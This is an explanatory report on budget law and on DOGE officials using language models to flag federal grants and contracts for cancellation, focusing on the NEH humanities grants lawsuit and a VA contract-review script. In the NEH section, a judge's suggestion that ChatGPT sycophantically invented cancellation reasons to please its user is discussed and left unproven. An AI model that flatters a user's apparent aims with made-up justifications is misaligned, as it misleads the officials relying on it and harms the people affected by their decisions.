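# AI recommendations to end government programs that the law requires

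## Programs required by law and how an AI system comes to recommend ending one

Since early 2025, US officials have used AI systems to review long lists of grants, contracts and regulations and pick out the ones to cancel. The systems were language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. When a model marked a program, grant, contract or rule as one to end, it was in effect making a termination recommendation, and officials then decided whether to act on it.

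Congress had required some of the programs on those lists. An agency may be right that such a program is useless and still have no power to end it. A model that is good at judging whether a program is worth the money can still be entirely wrong about whether the agency may end it, particularly if nobody has asked it to consider that. Explaining this error requires some American budget law and an account of how officials make the lists.

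### From a statute to a grant

A federal program usually begins with a statute that creates it or allows an agency to run it. The money comes from an appropriation, a law that gives an agency money for a stated purpose. The Constitution requires an appropriation before any money leaves the Treasury. The Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, releases the money to the agency. The agency then "obligates" it, which means it legally commits the money by signing a grant or contract, and pays it out over the following months or years. Regulations take fewer steps. Congress gives an agency the power or duty to make rules on a subject, and the agency writes them.

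Congress created the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund in section 60103 of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $27 billion for grants to states, cities, tribal governments and nonprofits, to finance low-carbon technology and other cuts in emissions. The EPA set up three grant programs with the money. According to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026), the agency awarded $20 billion through two of them in August 2024 to eight nonprofits, which were to finance loans for clean energy and efficiency projects. Someone who finds one of these grants on a list may see only a nonprofit's name, an amount and a line about clean energy, and not the statute behind the grant.

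Congress mandates some agency actions and leaves others to the agency's discretion. A statutory mandate is a duty that a legislature has placed on an agency by law, usually with the word "shall", and the agency cannot drop it on its own. Discretion is a choice that the law leaves to the agency, usually with the word "may". An agency has only the powers that some law gives it. An action beyond those powers, whether it starts or ends a program, is *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), and a court can set it aside.

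### Who may end what

In the simplest case, Congress requires the program by statute, for example by directing the Secretary to establish a grant program for rural clinics. The agency can reject a weak applicant or end a clinic's grant for violating the terms, but it must keep the program running unless Congress ends it by changing the statute.

Congress may instead order a result and leave the means open. A law that requires an agency to publish crop statistics every year probably does not name the firm that collects them. The agency can end that firm's contract only if its own staff or another firm can collect the statistics instead. So the same contract may be safe to cancel one year and not the next, depending on facts that are not in the contract.

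An agency can close a program that the law permits but does not require, as long as it has reasons, follows any procedure the law sets, and handles the program's money lawfully. If Congress appropriated funds only for that program, the agency may not keep the money just because it can close the program.

Mistakes are easiest to make when Congress orders an agency to spend money but does not name the recipients. The agency may choose among applicants and replace one with another, but it cannot decide to pay nobody. In 1975 the Supreme Court held, without dissent, that the head of the EPA could not allot to the states less than the full sums Congress had authorized under a 1972 water pollution law. Each cancellation in such a program can look lawful on its own, but an agency that cancels every grant and replaces none has ended a program that only Congress could end.

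### Keeping back the money

Impoundment occurs when the executive withholds or delays money that the legislature has appropriated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains in *Impoundment Control Act* that this can happen through inaction as well as action. Congress passed the act of that name in 1974 in response to executive refusals to spend. The act rests on the premise that the President must spend what Congress appropriates, and it allows two exceptions, both of which require a special message to Congress.

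One exception is a deferral, a temporary delay that cannot outlast the fiscal year. The President may defer spending to provide for contingencies, to capture savings from changed requirements or more efficient operations, or where another law specifically allows it, but not because he opposes the program. The other exception is a proposed rescission, a request that Congress permanently cancel the money. The President may propose one for policy reasons, but the money can be withheld for only 45 days of continuous session. Unless Congress passes a bill canceling the money in that time, the agency must make it available again. If the agency does not, the head of GAO can sue.

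An agency that is slow to spend money has not necessarily broken the Impoundment Control Act. It need not report a delay to Congress if legitimate program reasons make the delay unavoidable and officials do not intend to withhold the money. *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), by the Washington watchdog group CREW, gives the V-22 aircraft as an example of intentional withholding. The Department of Defense told Congress that it did not intend to go ahead with the V-22, and it kept withholding the money after Congress declined to act on the President's requests. This was an unauthorized deferral because the department was replacing Congress's policy decision with its own.

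The present administration reads the act as giving the President more power. In August 2025 the White House sent Congress a rescission message so late in the fiscal year that the funds would probably expire within the act's 45-day period. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* reports that the White House called this a "pocket rescission" in a statement and claimed authority for it under the 1974 act. Another message followed on September 25, 2026. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* that it covered $810 million, including $567 million for refugee resettlement. GAO replied four days later, in its letter *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, that the President may not withhold money until it expires.

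GAO has the stronger textual argument, since a 45-day limit means little if the executive can choose a 45-day period during which the money expires. But in practice the executive has a great deal of discretion. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, describes a body of law that approves very broad delegations to the executive and that courts often do not review.

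### A policy disagreement meets a mandatory appropriation

The EPA's cancellation of its climate grants is the clearest recent test of what an agency may do when it disagrees with the law behind a grant, though AI played no part in it. On March 11, 2025, the EPA sent termination notices to all the recipients under the two programs. It cited concerns about fraud, waste and the award process, as well as "misalignment with the Agency's priorities". JURIST reports that five grantees with a combined total of roughly $16 billion sued, while Olivia Guarna writes in Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* that all the awardees did.

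District judge Tanya Chutkan blocked the terminations in April 2025. She said the EPA did not produce evidence of fraud when asked and shifted to more general concerns about oversight (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*, Associated Press). The remaining disagreement was about policy.

The government mainly argues that the case is in the wrong court. It calls the matter a contract dispute, and contract disputes with the United States belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot order an agency to do or stop doing something. The government also argues that nothing requires it to make these grants to these groups. This narrow point seems correct, since Congress had not named the recipients. The nonprofits reply that the EPA undercut the spending on entire programs that Congress had required, rather than dropping one or two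 grantees. The notices also came after the law's September 30, 2024 deadline for committing the money, so it was far from clear that the EPA could have chosen other recipients.

A divided three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court sided with the government in September 2025. The full court reheard the case and upheld Chutkan's order on August 4, 2026, in a short unsigned judgment without an opinion (*Climate United Fund v. Citibank*, 2026). Six of the ten judges found that the EPA had probably violated a mandatory appropriation by trying to end the grants and take back money already in the recipients' accounts "based solely on a policy disagreement" with section 60103.

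In July 2025 Congress repealed section 60103 and took back the money the EPA had not yet obligated. Five judges thought the old rules probably still applied to money already paid out. Four thought the EPA could now terminate the grants without violating the section. One of those four, Chief Judge Srinivasan, would have voted to block the terminations if Congress had not repealed the section. Counting him, seven of the ten judges would have blocked them under the law as it stood when the EPA acted. The court tied on whether section 60103 still limits what the EPA may do to these grants in future.

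The ruling is preliminary, based on what the nonprofits are likely to prove, and they have not received their money. The funds stay frozen during the appeal under an agreement that Guillén and Chemnick (2026) described in *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket*. The government asked the Supreme Court on November 2 to take the case, and the Court had not answered by December 3, according to Johansson (2026) in *EPA climate grants*. Phillis notes, however, that the Supreme Court has sided with the government over cancelled medical research and teacher training grants. Two weeks after the Washington ruling, a different appeals court halted an order that the EPA revive a separate $2.8 billion grant program, as Clark (2026) reported in *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*. An agency that ends a program unlawfully may therefore keep it closed for years, or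 permanently if the challengers sued in the wrong court.

### The orders of February 2025

Three executive orders created the task that officials later gave to language models. None of the orders mentions AI, and all three date from the first weeks of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump created within the executive branch in January 2025.

The broadest order on grants and contracts is Executive Order 14222, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025). It gave each agency head 30 days to review all existing contracts and grants covered by the order, in consultation with the leader of the agency's DOGE team. Agency heads were to terminate or modify them "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law", to cut spending or redirect it toward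 efficiency and the administration's policies. The order covers "discretionary spending", which in budget language means money that Congress sets through regular appropriations acts, as opposed to programs like Social Security, whose spending follows from permanent law. The term does not mean that an agency can choose whether to spend the money.

Executive Order 14219, *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), gave agency heads 60 days to list regulations in seven classes. Some classes concern legality, such as rules that are not based on the best reading of the statute. Others concern cost, such as rules whose public benefits do not outweigh their burden on private parties. No class covers rules that a statute requires, and a rule can easily be both expensive and required by law.

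Only Order 14217, the Federal Register's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), directly addresses which functions the law requires. It directs the elimination of "non-statutory components and functions" and the reduction of statutory ones to the legal minimum, but only at four small bodies, among them the United States Institute of Peace and the Inter-American Foundation. Their heads had 14 days to report which of their functions were required by statute, and to what extent. The same order shows that ending a program can be simple when the President has the power to do it. To close the Presidential Management Fellows Program, Trump revoked one earlier president's order, amended another's, and told the personnel office to start withdrawing the regulations.

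Each of the three orders has a clause requiring officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". The clause means that the President did not order anyone to break a mandate, and an official who does so cannot use the order as a defense. But it doesn't assign anyone to check the law item by item or set aside time for checking, and the orders create no right that an outsider could enforce in court. This leaves the agency head responsible for both the legal question and the deadline.

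Order 14222 also excludes direct assistance to individuals. Cutting off one person's benefit differs from ending a program because it usually depends on facts about that person, such as their earnings in a given month. The benefit remains available to others, and the person can often appeal. Ending a program depends on what Congress required, and many of the people who lose by it never held a grant or received a letter, so they have nothing to appeal. Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal all involved payments to individuals. Their lessons about crude tests and inadequate checking may well apply to programs, but their lessons about hearings and appeals apply less well.

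### From a list to a cancellation

Thirty days is little time for staff to read all of an agency's grants and contracts, but a language model can get through them in hours. The details vary, but the process is usually similar. Staff export a list from the agency's records showing each item's recipient, amount, dates and purpose. Someone writes a prompt, the instructions and material given to the model, which includes a test such as whether the item serves a certain priority or whether the agency could do without it. The model returns a label for each item, sometimes with a line of explanation. The labels go into a spreadsheet, which officials sort and trim before a person with authority signs off.

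The best time to account for the law is when staff build the list. If they include the statute and appropriation behind each item, every later step can use that information, and staff can remove items under a clear mandate before the list goes to the model. This requires people who know the programs, as well as time, which the agency already lacked.

Without those columns, the project description usually leaves out the law, because applicants describe what their project will do for readers who already know which program is paying. The model then has only the description and whatever it learned about the program in training. It might interpret the statute well if it were given the text.

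Whoever writes the prompt has another chance to catch a legal requirement, by pasting in the relevant section of the law, asking whether it gives the agency a duty or a choice, and allowing the answer "cannot tell". The designers of the tool that sorted regulations did at least ask a legal question, whether a statute requires each one. For the humanities grants, on which a federal court has since ruled, the question was about the subject of the grants. A grant's subject is easy to label, but it is a proxy for what matters, which is whether the agency can lawfully and sensibly stop paying.

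The remaining check is the person who signs. A lawyer or program officer could compare each marked item with its statute, and for many items this would not be hard. But a reviewer who is given only a label, an amount and one line of reasoning has no more of the law in front of them than the model had, and must look up the statute for every item before the deadline.

Suppose that one of the EPA climate grants had gone through such a process in March 2025. The description would have mentioned finance for clean energy. A model asked whether this fitted the administration's priorities would have correctly answered no. To answer the legal question, it would have needed section 60103 and the knowledge that the money was already in the recipient's account and that the EPA was about to cancel all the other grants. The last fact is the hardest to supply, because a model that processes one row at a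 time is not shown that the rows together make up the program.

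## The humanities grants that ChatGPT helped to cancel

In the first three days of April 2025, two DOGE officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that pays for research, teaching, archives and public programs in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. One of the officials had picked out many of the grants by running short project descriptions through ChatGPT, without giving it the statute that authorizes them. Three scholarly associations led by the American Council of Learned Societies sued, as did the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees, and on May 7, 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for them. Her 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) draws on spreadsheets, emails and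 sworn testimony, so it gives an unusually complete account of how officials used a model's answers to cancel grants.

### What Congress wrote

Congress created the NEH in 1965. Section 956(c) of title 20 of the US Code authorizes the agency's chairperson to make grants for ten purposes. Several are very general, such as supporting the publication of scholarly works. The fourth covers programs and research that reach or reflect the diversity of American heritage, including the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community". When choosing recipients, the chairperson "shall give particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

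The law mostly leaves the choice of grants to the NEH's discretion. The chairperson "is authorized" to make grants and no scholar has a right to one, so the NEH could have turned down any of these projects at the application stage. The agency's legal duties mostly concern how it decides. A National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chairperson and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints, must review the applications. The chairperson may not approve or reject one before receiving the Council's recommendation, except when the Council takes too long or has delegated decisions on grants of $30,000 or less. Panels of experts and NEH staff assess each proposal before the Council sees it. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who has twice served as acting chairman, testified that chairs accept the Council's advice more than 90 percent of the time.

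Section 959 gives the chairperson only narrow remedies after an award. Recipients must report on their spending and results. If the chairperson finds that a recipient has substantially failed to satisfy the purposes of the grant, the chairperson may count this against future applications, forbid the recipient to use the NEH's name, or require a disclaimer on anything published. A government-wide grant regulation lets agencies terminate awards in some circumstances, but the NEH hardly ever did so. Wolfson could remember only "a couple" of terminations in roughly two decades at the NEH, and the examples that came to mind involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

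### From staff ratings to a cancellation list

NEH staff began the review before DOGE arrived. Executive orders in January 2025 had required agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". For each grant made since President Biden took office in January 2021, staff rated the connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They did not cancel any grants at this stage.

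Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience in government, administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He put a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde National Park with Native American guides under "Craziest Grants". The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Fox did not search for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". Fox maintained that he later discarded this list, but McMahon treated it as part of how DOGE selected grants.

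On March 13 Wolfson sent the two men the staff ratings. Fox marked as DEI the grants that staff had rated high risk, along with some rated medium or low. He then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 descriptions with the same prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT was to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation, and to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

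Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and testified that he did not know how the model interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh worked from a column in a spreadsheet. Neither had read the grant applications, and Fox did not supply them to the model.

The prompt made "yes" an easy answer, because a project about almost any group of people relates to DEI "at all" if the phrase is read broadly. The limit of 120 characters, about twenty words, left room to mention a connection but not to weigh whether it mattered, and the model could not answer "unclear". McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had also worked out that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and had made some up to please the user, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. This is possible, but the record does not establish it, and the wording of the prompt explains much of the tendency to answer "yes" without it. The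 model did answer "no" to some descriptions.

Fox merged the two sets into one spreadsheet with 1,057 grants marked as DEI. Each had a "DEI Rationale", which was either a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement or a sentence copied word for word from ChatGPT. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, received the list without learning where the sentences came from. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for identifying grants to terminate.

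McDonald objected. The NEH had been preparing to cancel the grants that its own staff had marked, but he thought the others were harmless. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that where the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected McDonald's recommendation. On March 31 Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that nobody at the White House or the budget office had pressed them, and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

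That left roughly 400 grants from the Biden years that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these were wasteful too, unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. About 1,477 grants ended up on the cancellation lists. DOGE spared about 40, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. When lawyers asked McDonald why a grant for encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the Revolutionary era had survived, he did not know.

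Fox and a DOGE lawyer drafted the termination letters. Fox sent them from an email address outside the NEH's usual system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McDonald had allowed the use of his name but did not type it himself. In the version that McMahon reproduces, DOGE told grantees that an executive order of February 19, 2025 required the NEH to eliminate "all non-statutorily required activities and functions". That order, number 14217, does not mention the NEH. Even if it had applied, someone would have had to work out which of the NEH's activities the law requires, and nothing in the record indicates that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the statute. DOGE also told each grantee that the grant failed to comply with its terms, although it had made no such finding about any of them. The letter did not mention DEI.

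### The 27-document record

A grantee could not have guessed from this letter that ChatGPT was involved, and for months the court did not know either. When someone challenges an agency's decision, the agency normally has to produce the administrative record, meaning the documents it relied on, and the court uses that record to review the decision. The government produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. None explained who had chosen the grants or how, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI.

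In December 2025 the court ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery, in which one side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The government was slow to produce the documents, which eventually numbered about 3,700. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* quotes a February 2026 order in which McMahon, "quite tired" of the disputes, told the lawyers, "Produce the documents now." The new documents included the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. The plaintiffs also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. Some messages were gone because the officials had used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion. McMahon declined to penalize the government for this, since the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

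Discovery changed the outcome of one claim. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations because they probably violated the First Amendment, but she found that the plaintiffs had not shown that DOGE had likely acted *ultra vires*. At that point they could not show who had made the decision. Once they had the emails between Fox and McDonald, she ruled for them on this claim too.

### Three grants read against the statute

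One of the cancelled grants would have paid to digitize African American newspapers from mid-twentieth-century Los Angeles and the Bay Area. ChatGPT answered "yes" because the project "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". That is a defensible answer to Fox's question, but it also nearly paraphrases section 956(c)(4), which directs the NEH to support the culture of minority communities. Another of the ten purposes is to preserve materials important to research and public understanding. The grant was therefore listed for cancellation because of the same features that made it a good fit for the program.

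A second grant supported a free scholarly edition of all the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome. The recorded rationale for calling it DEI was that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". That is true, and it is a reason to classify the project as humanities, which Congress defined to include language, history and jurisprudence, but not as DEI in any usual sense. The grant also falls under the purpose of publishing scholarly works.

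The third project, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "yes", summarized the description in a sentence and added "#DEI". The answer was well over 120 characters long and started with "This description", one of the two phrases that the prompt prohibited, which suggests that nobody was reading the output very carefully. The statute does not determine whether this project deserved money. It was eligible as history, and a chairperson could have declined to fund it in the first place. But ChatGPT's sentence gave no reason to end it, whether based on DEI, merit or law.

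McDonald did not oppose cancelling DEI grants, but he rejected several of the rationales when lawyers showed them to him. He did not think that the newspaper project involved DEI. ChatGPT had marked another project, a plan to digitize antique medical books with liftable paper flaps, for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said that this rationale "mischaracterizes the grant".

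### The three holdings

McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to carry them out.

The speech holding depends on whose speech the NEH pays for. When the government promotes its own message, it can choose what to say and whom to hire to say it. But the NEH funds scholars to express their own ideas. They keep the copyright, and the grant terms require them to make clear that their views are not necessarily the agency's. McMahon held that officials in such a program may not withdraw a grant because they dislike its viewpoint. She treated DEI as a viewpoint, roughly the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. The government did not dispute that it had ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI.

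The government replied that it does not have to subsidize everything. It relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let the government keep family planning funds away from abortion. McMahon answered that in *Rust*, Congress had written the limit into the statute and left the responsible official to apply it. By contrast, Congress had asked the NEH to fund work on minorities.

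McMahon also held that ending grants because they dated from the Biden years punished grantees for a perceived political association. This holding seems easier to attack on appeal, because expert panels and the Council had recommended these projects, and a historian who won a grant in 2023 may have had no connection to the Biden administration. McMahon considered the perception enough, since it was officials' reason for acting.

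The most telling comparison for the equal protection claim is between two projects about veterans. One would have held discussions on Chinese American veterans of the Second World War and later conflicts, and ChatGPT marked it as DEI. The other brought together veterans, active military and residents of West Texas to read literature about war, and ChatGPT said it was not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". McMahon saw no difference between them in waste or merit, only in ethnicity. Courts apply their strictest test when the government classifies by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion, and a somewhat less strict one for sex. The government argued that it had not classified by any of these, so it needed only a rational reason, such as cutting waste or rewarding merit. But nobody at DOGE had compared the projects' merit, and McMahon found that the terminations would fail even that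 test.

Fox's testimony hurt the government's case on this point. Asked why a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Louisianans, counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race." McMahon treated the use of race to select grants as enough. An appeals court might disagree on the law, because DOGE was sorting projects by the people they were about, and the scholars who held the grants could be of any race.

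The simplest holding is that DOGE acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal authority. Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the chairperson. It did not create DOGE or give it any power over the grants, and the executive orders left the decisions to agency heads, with DOGE as adviser. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, but McMahon pointed to the emails, the rejected recommendation and the letters that Fox sent, and called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". She also noted that the government had told the Supreme Court, in a dispute over access to DOGE's records, that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

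In 2025 the Supreme Court restricted *ultra vires* claims of this type to cases where an agency both exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. McMahon reasoned that DOGE's situation was more basic, because DOGE had no delegated power to exceed. That is persuasive as common sense, but it is also the step the government has most reason to contest.

### The argument that ChatGPT made the classifications

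The government also argued that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. It said Fox had used the tool only as an "intermediary step", to bring out the context in the descriptions and to inform the rationales.

McMahon dismissed this argument. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and then adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had let continue after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the chatbot. She ruled that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government’s own for constitutional purposes".

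The defense also had a factual problem because Fox agreed with ChatGPT. One cancelled grant was for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave laborers. Fox, the official who prepared the list, testified that the film was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalized female voices during the Holocaust. Even if a court could treat the model as a separate actor, Fox had given the same reason himself.

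The opinion comes from a district court, so it does not bind other courts. But its rule that an agency cannot disclaim a model's classifications would be hard to do without. Otherwise, an agency could avoid responsibility for almost any criterion by having a model apply it.

### Whether a better model would have changed the result

The tool was bad and DOGE used it badly, but McMahon made clear that this was not what made the terminations unlawful. The government had argued that the grantees could not sue as a class because the court would have to examine whether each grant was DEI. She replied that of course many were not, and that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". Once a grant had the label, DOGE marked it for termination.

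If Fox had used a much stronger model, with a careful definition of DEI and the full applications, it would presumably have cleared the Roman laws and the history of plastics, along with a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the Boston Pops recordings, both of which ChatGPT had marked. It would still have marked the African American newspapers, probably with a better explanation. The speech claim would have come out the same way, and might even have been easier to prove, because the list would have matched the disfavored viewpoint more closely. The *ultra vires* claim would not have changed, because the list's accuracy had no bearing on whether DOGE had the power to act on it.

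The better model would not have saved many of the mislabeled grants either, because a "no" would have moved them into the group of about 400 that DOGE cancelled anyway. But a correct label would have made them eligible for the list of grants to keep, since Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on it. The Boston Pops tapes, which McMahon notes are full of Sousa marches, might have been kept.

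A different definition of DEI could have affected the equal protection claim. If Fox had defined it as, for example, giving preference to participants of a certain race, a model that applied the definition faithfully would not have flagged a film about a massacre. But Fox agreed with ChatGPT about that film, so a definition he wrote himself would probably have covered it.

If McDonald had chosen the grants himself, the *ultra vires* holding would have lost its main support. The government-wide regulation allows an agency to terminate an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", though only "to the extent authorized by law". McMahon ruled that the regulation gave DOGE no authority, but she did not decide how far an NEH chairperson could use it. Her order leaves room for a chairperson to review the grants individually and end some on lawful grounds, which might well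 succeed. The constitutional problems would have remained, however, if McDonald had applied DOGE's criteria himself.

Fox could also have asked the model a legal question. If he had pasted in section 956(c) and asked which grants served none of its ten purposes, the model would probably have listed very few, because the purposes are broad and the projects had already been through the NEH's own review. Such a short list would have been little help to officials who, in McDonald's words, wanted "a clean slate". If asked, a capable model could also have told him that Congress had given the decision to the chairperson.

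### Voiding a termination without ordering payment

McMahon declared the terminations void but did not order the government to pay anyone, because the Tucker Act reserves contract claims of more than $10,000 for the Court of Federal Claims. A case belongs in that court if the claimed right comes from a contract and the plaintiff essentially wants money.

The government argued that this covers every dispute over a cancelled grant, and it could cite two recent Supreme Court orders. In the teacher training case, the Court suspended an order that required the Education Department to pay what it owed on past grants and to keep paying. In the medical research case, the justices split. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the outcome, thought challenges to the individual terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, while a challenge to the policy behind them could stay in a district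 court.

McMahon read both orders narrowly. They came on emergency applications and concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, but the plaintiffs in her case relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of legal authority. The Court of Federal Claims cannot rule on those questions, so if the government were right, no court could hear the case. She left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided.

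In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a court may set aside an unlawful decision even if the government will then have to pay out money, because the payment is a by-product of the ruling. The NEH order likewise sets aside the terminations rather than awarding money. The government must rescind the termination notices and treat them as having no legal effect, which puts the grants back in force. It may not use the terminations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere, or cancel these grants again on the same or similar grounds. How much the NEH owes a particular scholar, and when, depends on the grant agreement. If the agency refuses to pay, the dispute becomes a contract claim for a different court.

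The grantees cannot pursue both routes at once, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while a suit on substantially the same facts is pending in another court. For some, a later payment is also a poor substitute. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Penn State, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the antiquities trade. According to her complaint, the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. The grant period ended on April 30, 2026, a week before the ruling.

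The scholarly associations had originally challenged the dismantling of the NEH as a whole, including the closure of programs and the loss of staff, and had argued that it violated the Impoundment Control Act. McMahon dismissed that part of the case in July 2025, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of direct injury that gives someone standing to sue. She therefore did not decide whether an agency that cancels nearly all its grants has broken a duty to run its programs or spend its appropriation. The associations appealed the dismissal that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

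The government has appealed the 2026 ruling. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about grants to University of California researchers, which two federal agencies had tried to cancel for conflicting with the President's policies on DEI, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. McMahon had drawn on a 2025 appeals court decision in *Thakur v. Trump*, a suit also brought by University of California researchers, in which the judges found signs that the government had aimed to suppress speech favorable to DEI. The Supreme Court's refusal is mildly good news for the humanities grantees, but it sets no precedent, and the justices can decline a case for many reasons unrelated to its merits. They may still use the EPA climate grants case, in which the government makes the same argument about contracts, to address which court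 should hear such disputes.

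## The tool that marked veterans' contracts for cancellation

Justin Fox's question about the humanities grants was a few lines long. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), another member of DOGE wrote a far longer prompt to sort contracts, with levels of importance, seventeen exceptions and long lists of services to cut. This prompt was more sensible in one respect, because its author wanted to spare whatever patients needed. But it included nothing about what the law requires the VA to do, and in at least one case the model had no information about the contract either.

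The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and over nine million veterans rely on it for health care. It buys much of the supporting work from private firms, including boiler maintenance, cancer registries and places in nursing homes.

### Cancellations before the script

Before this script existed, VA officials had already listed contracts for cancellation, including some for work the law requires. According to The Spokesman-Review, DOGE had told Secretary Doug Collins to cut 10 percent of the department's $67 billion in contracts, the share it estimated to be waste. In late February 2025 Collins announced hundreds of cancellations and said the money had been going to things like PowerPoint slides and meeting minutes. ABC News (2025) reported that the list included legally required technical inspections of medical equipment. The VA paused some of the cancellations, and in early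 March it replaced a list of more than 870 contracts with one of 585. *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025) describes this as the first step in an audit of nearly 90,000 contracts.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer and founder of the small e-commerce company Gumroad, joined DOGE's work at the VA on March 17. He had no experience in government or health care and no formal training in AI. His first task was to review contracts under the executive order that gave agencies 30 days to do so. *DOGE Days*, his diary of the job, describes the existing method as slow, with staff finding each contract's PDF, contacting whoever was responsible, and working out whether the VA needed the contract. He proposed a script that would extract the text from each PDF, have a language model flag candidates for cancellation, and list them in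 a spreadsheet.

ProPublica (2025) reported that he finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He said that reviewing 90,000 contracts in the time allowed was impossible "unless you write some code", but added, "But even then it's not really possible."

Lavingia published the script in late March with Elon Musk's permission. Reporters had also obtained the code and some of its results from a source, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). This let them compare the instructions with what the model did. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the prompt's wording.

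### Two passes over the first few pages

The script called the model twice for each contract, starting both times with the same general instructions. These specified some of what to keep and what to cut before the model had copied out the contract number. Electronic medical records were to be kept. Diversity programs were "munchable", Lavingia's word for something to cut, and so was any service that VA employees could easily handle.

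The first pass was supposed only to collect facts. The model had to fill in ten fields, including the vendor, a description, the total value, the money still to be spent, and whether the contract was a type that lets an agency order goods or services as needed. If the model could not find something, it was supposed to write "Not found".

On the second pass, the script gave the model the opening of the contract again and prompted it to decide whether the contract should be cancelled. The model was to keep contracts at "Level 0", direct patient care such as a bedside nurse, and "Level 1", necessary consultants whose work the VA could not bring in-house. It was to mark anything at "Level 2+", described as "multiple layers removed from veterans care", as munchable.

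On each pass, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, a few pages that ProPublica notes contain only sparse summary information. OpenAI already had models that could take over fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had under contract. That explains the limit on a single request, but not why the script could not read a long contract in several pieces or look up its value in USASpending, the public database of federal spending.

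### "Direct patient care" as the test

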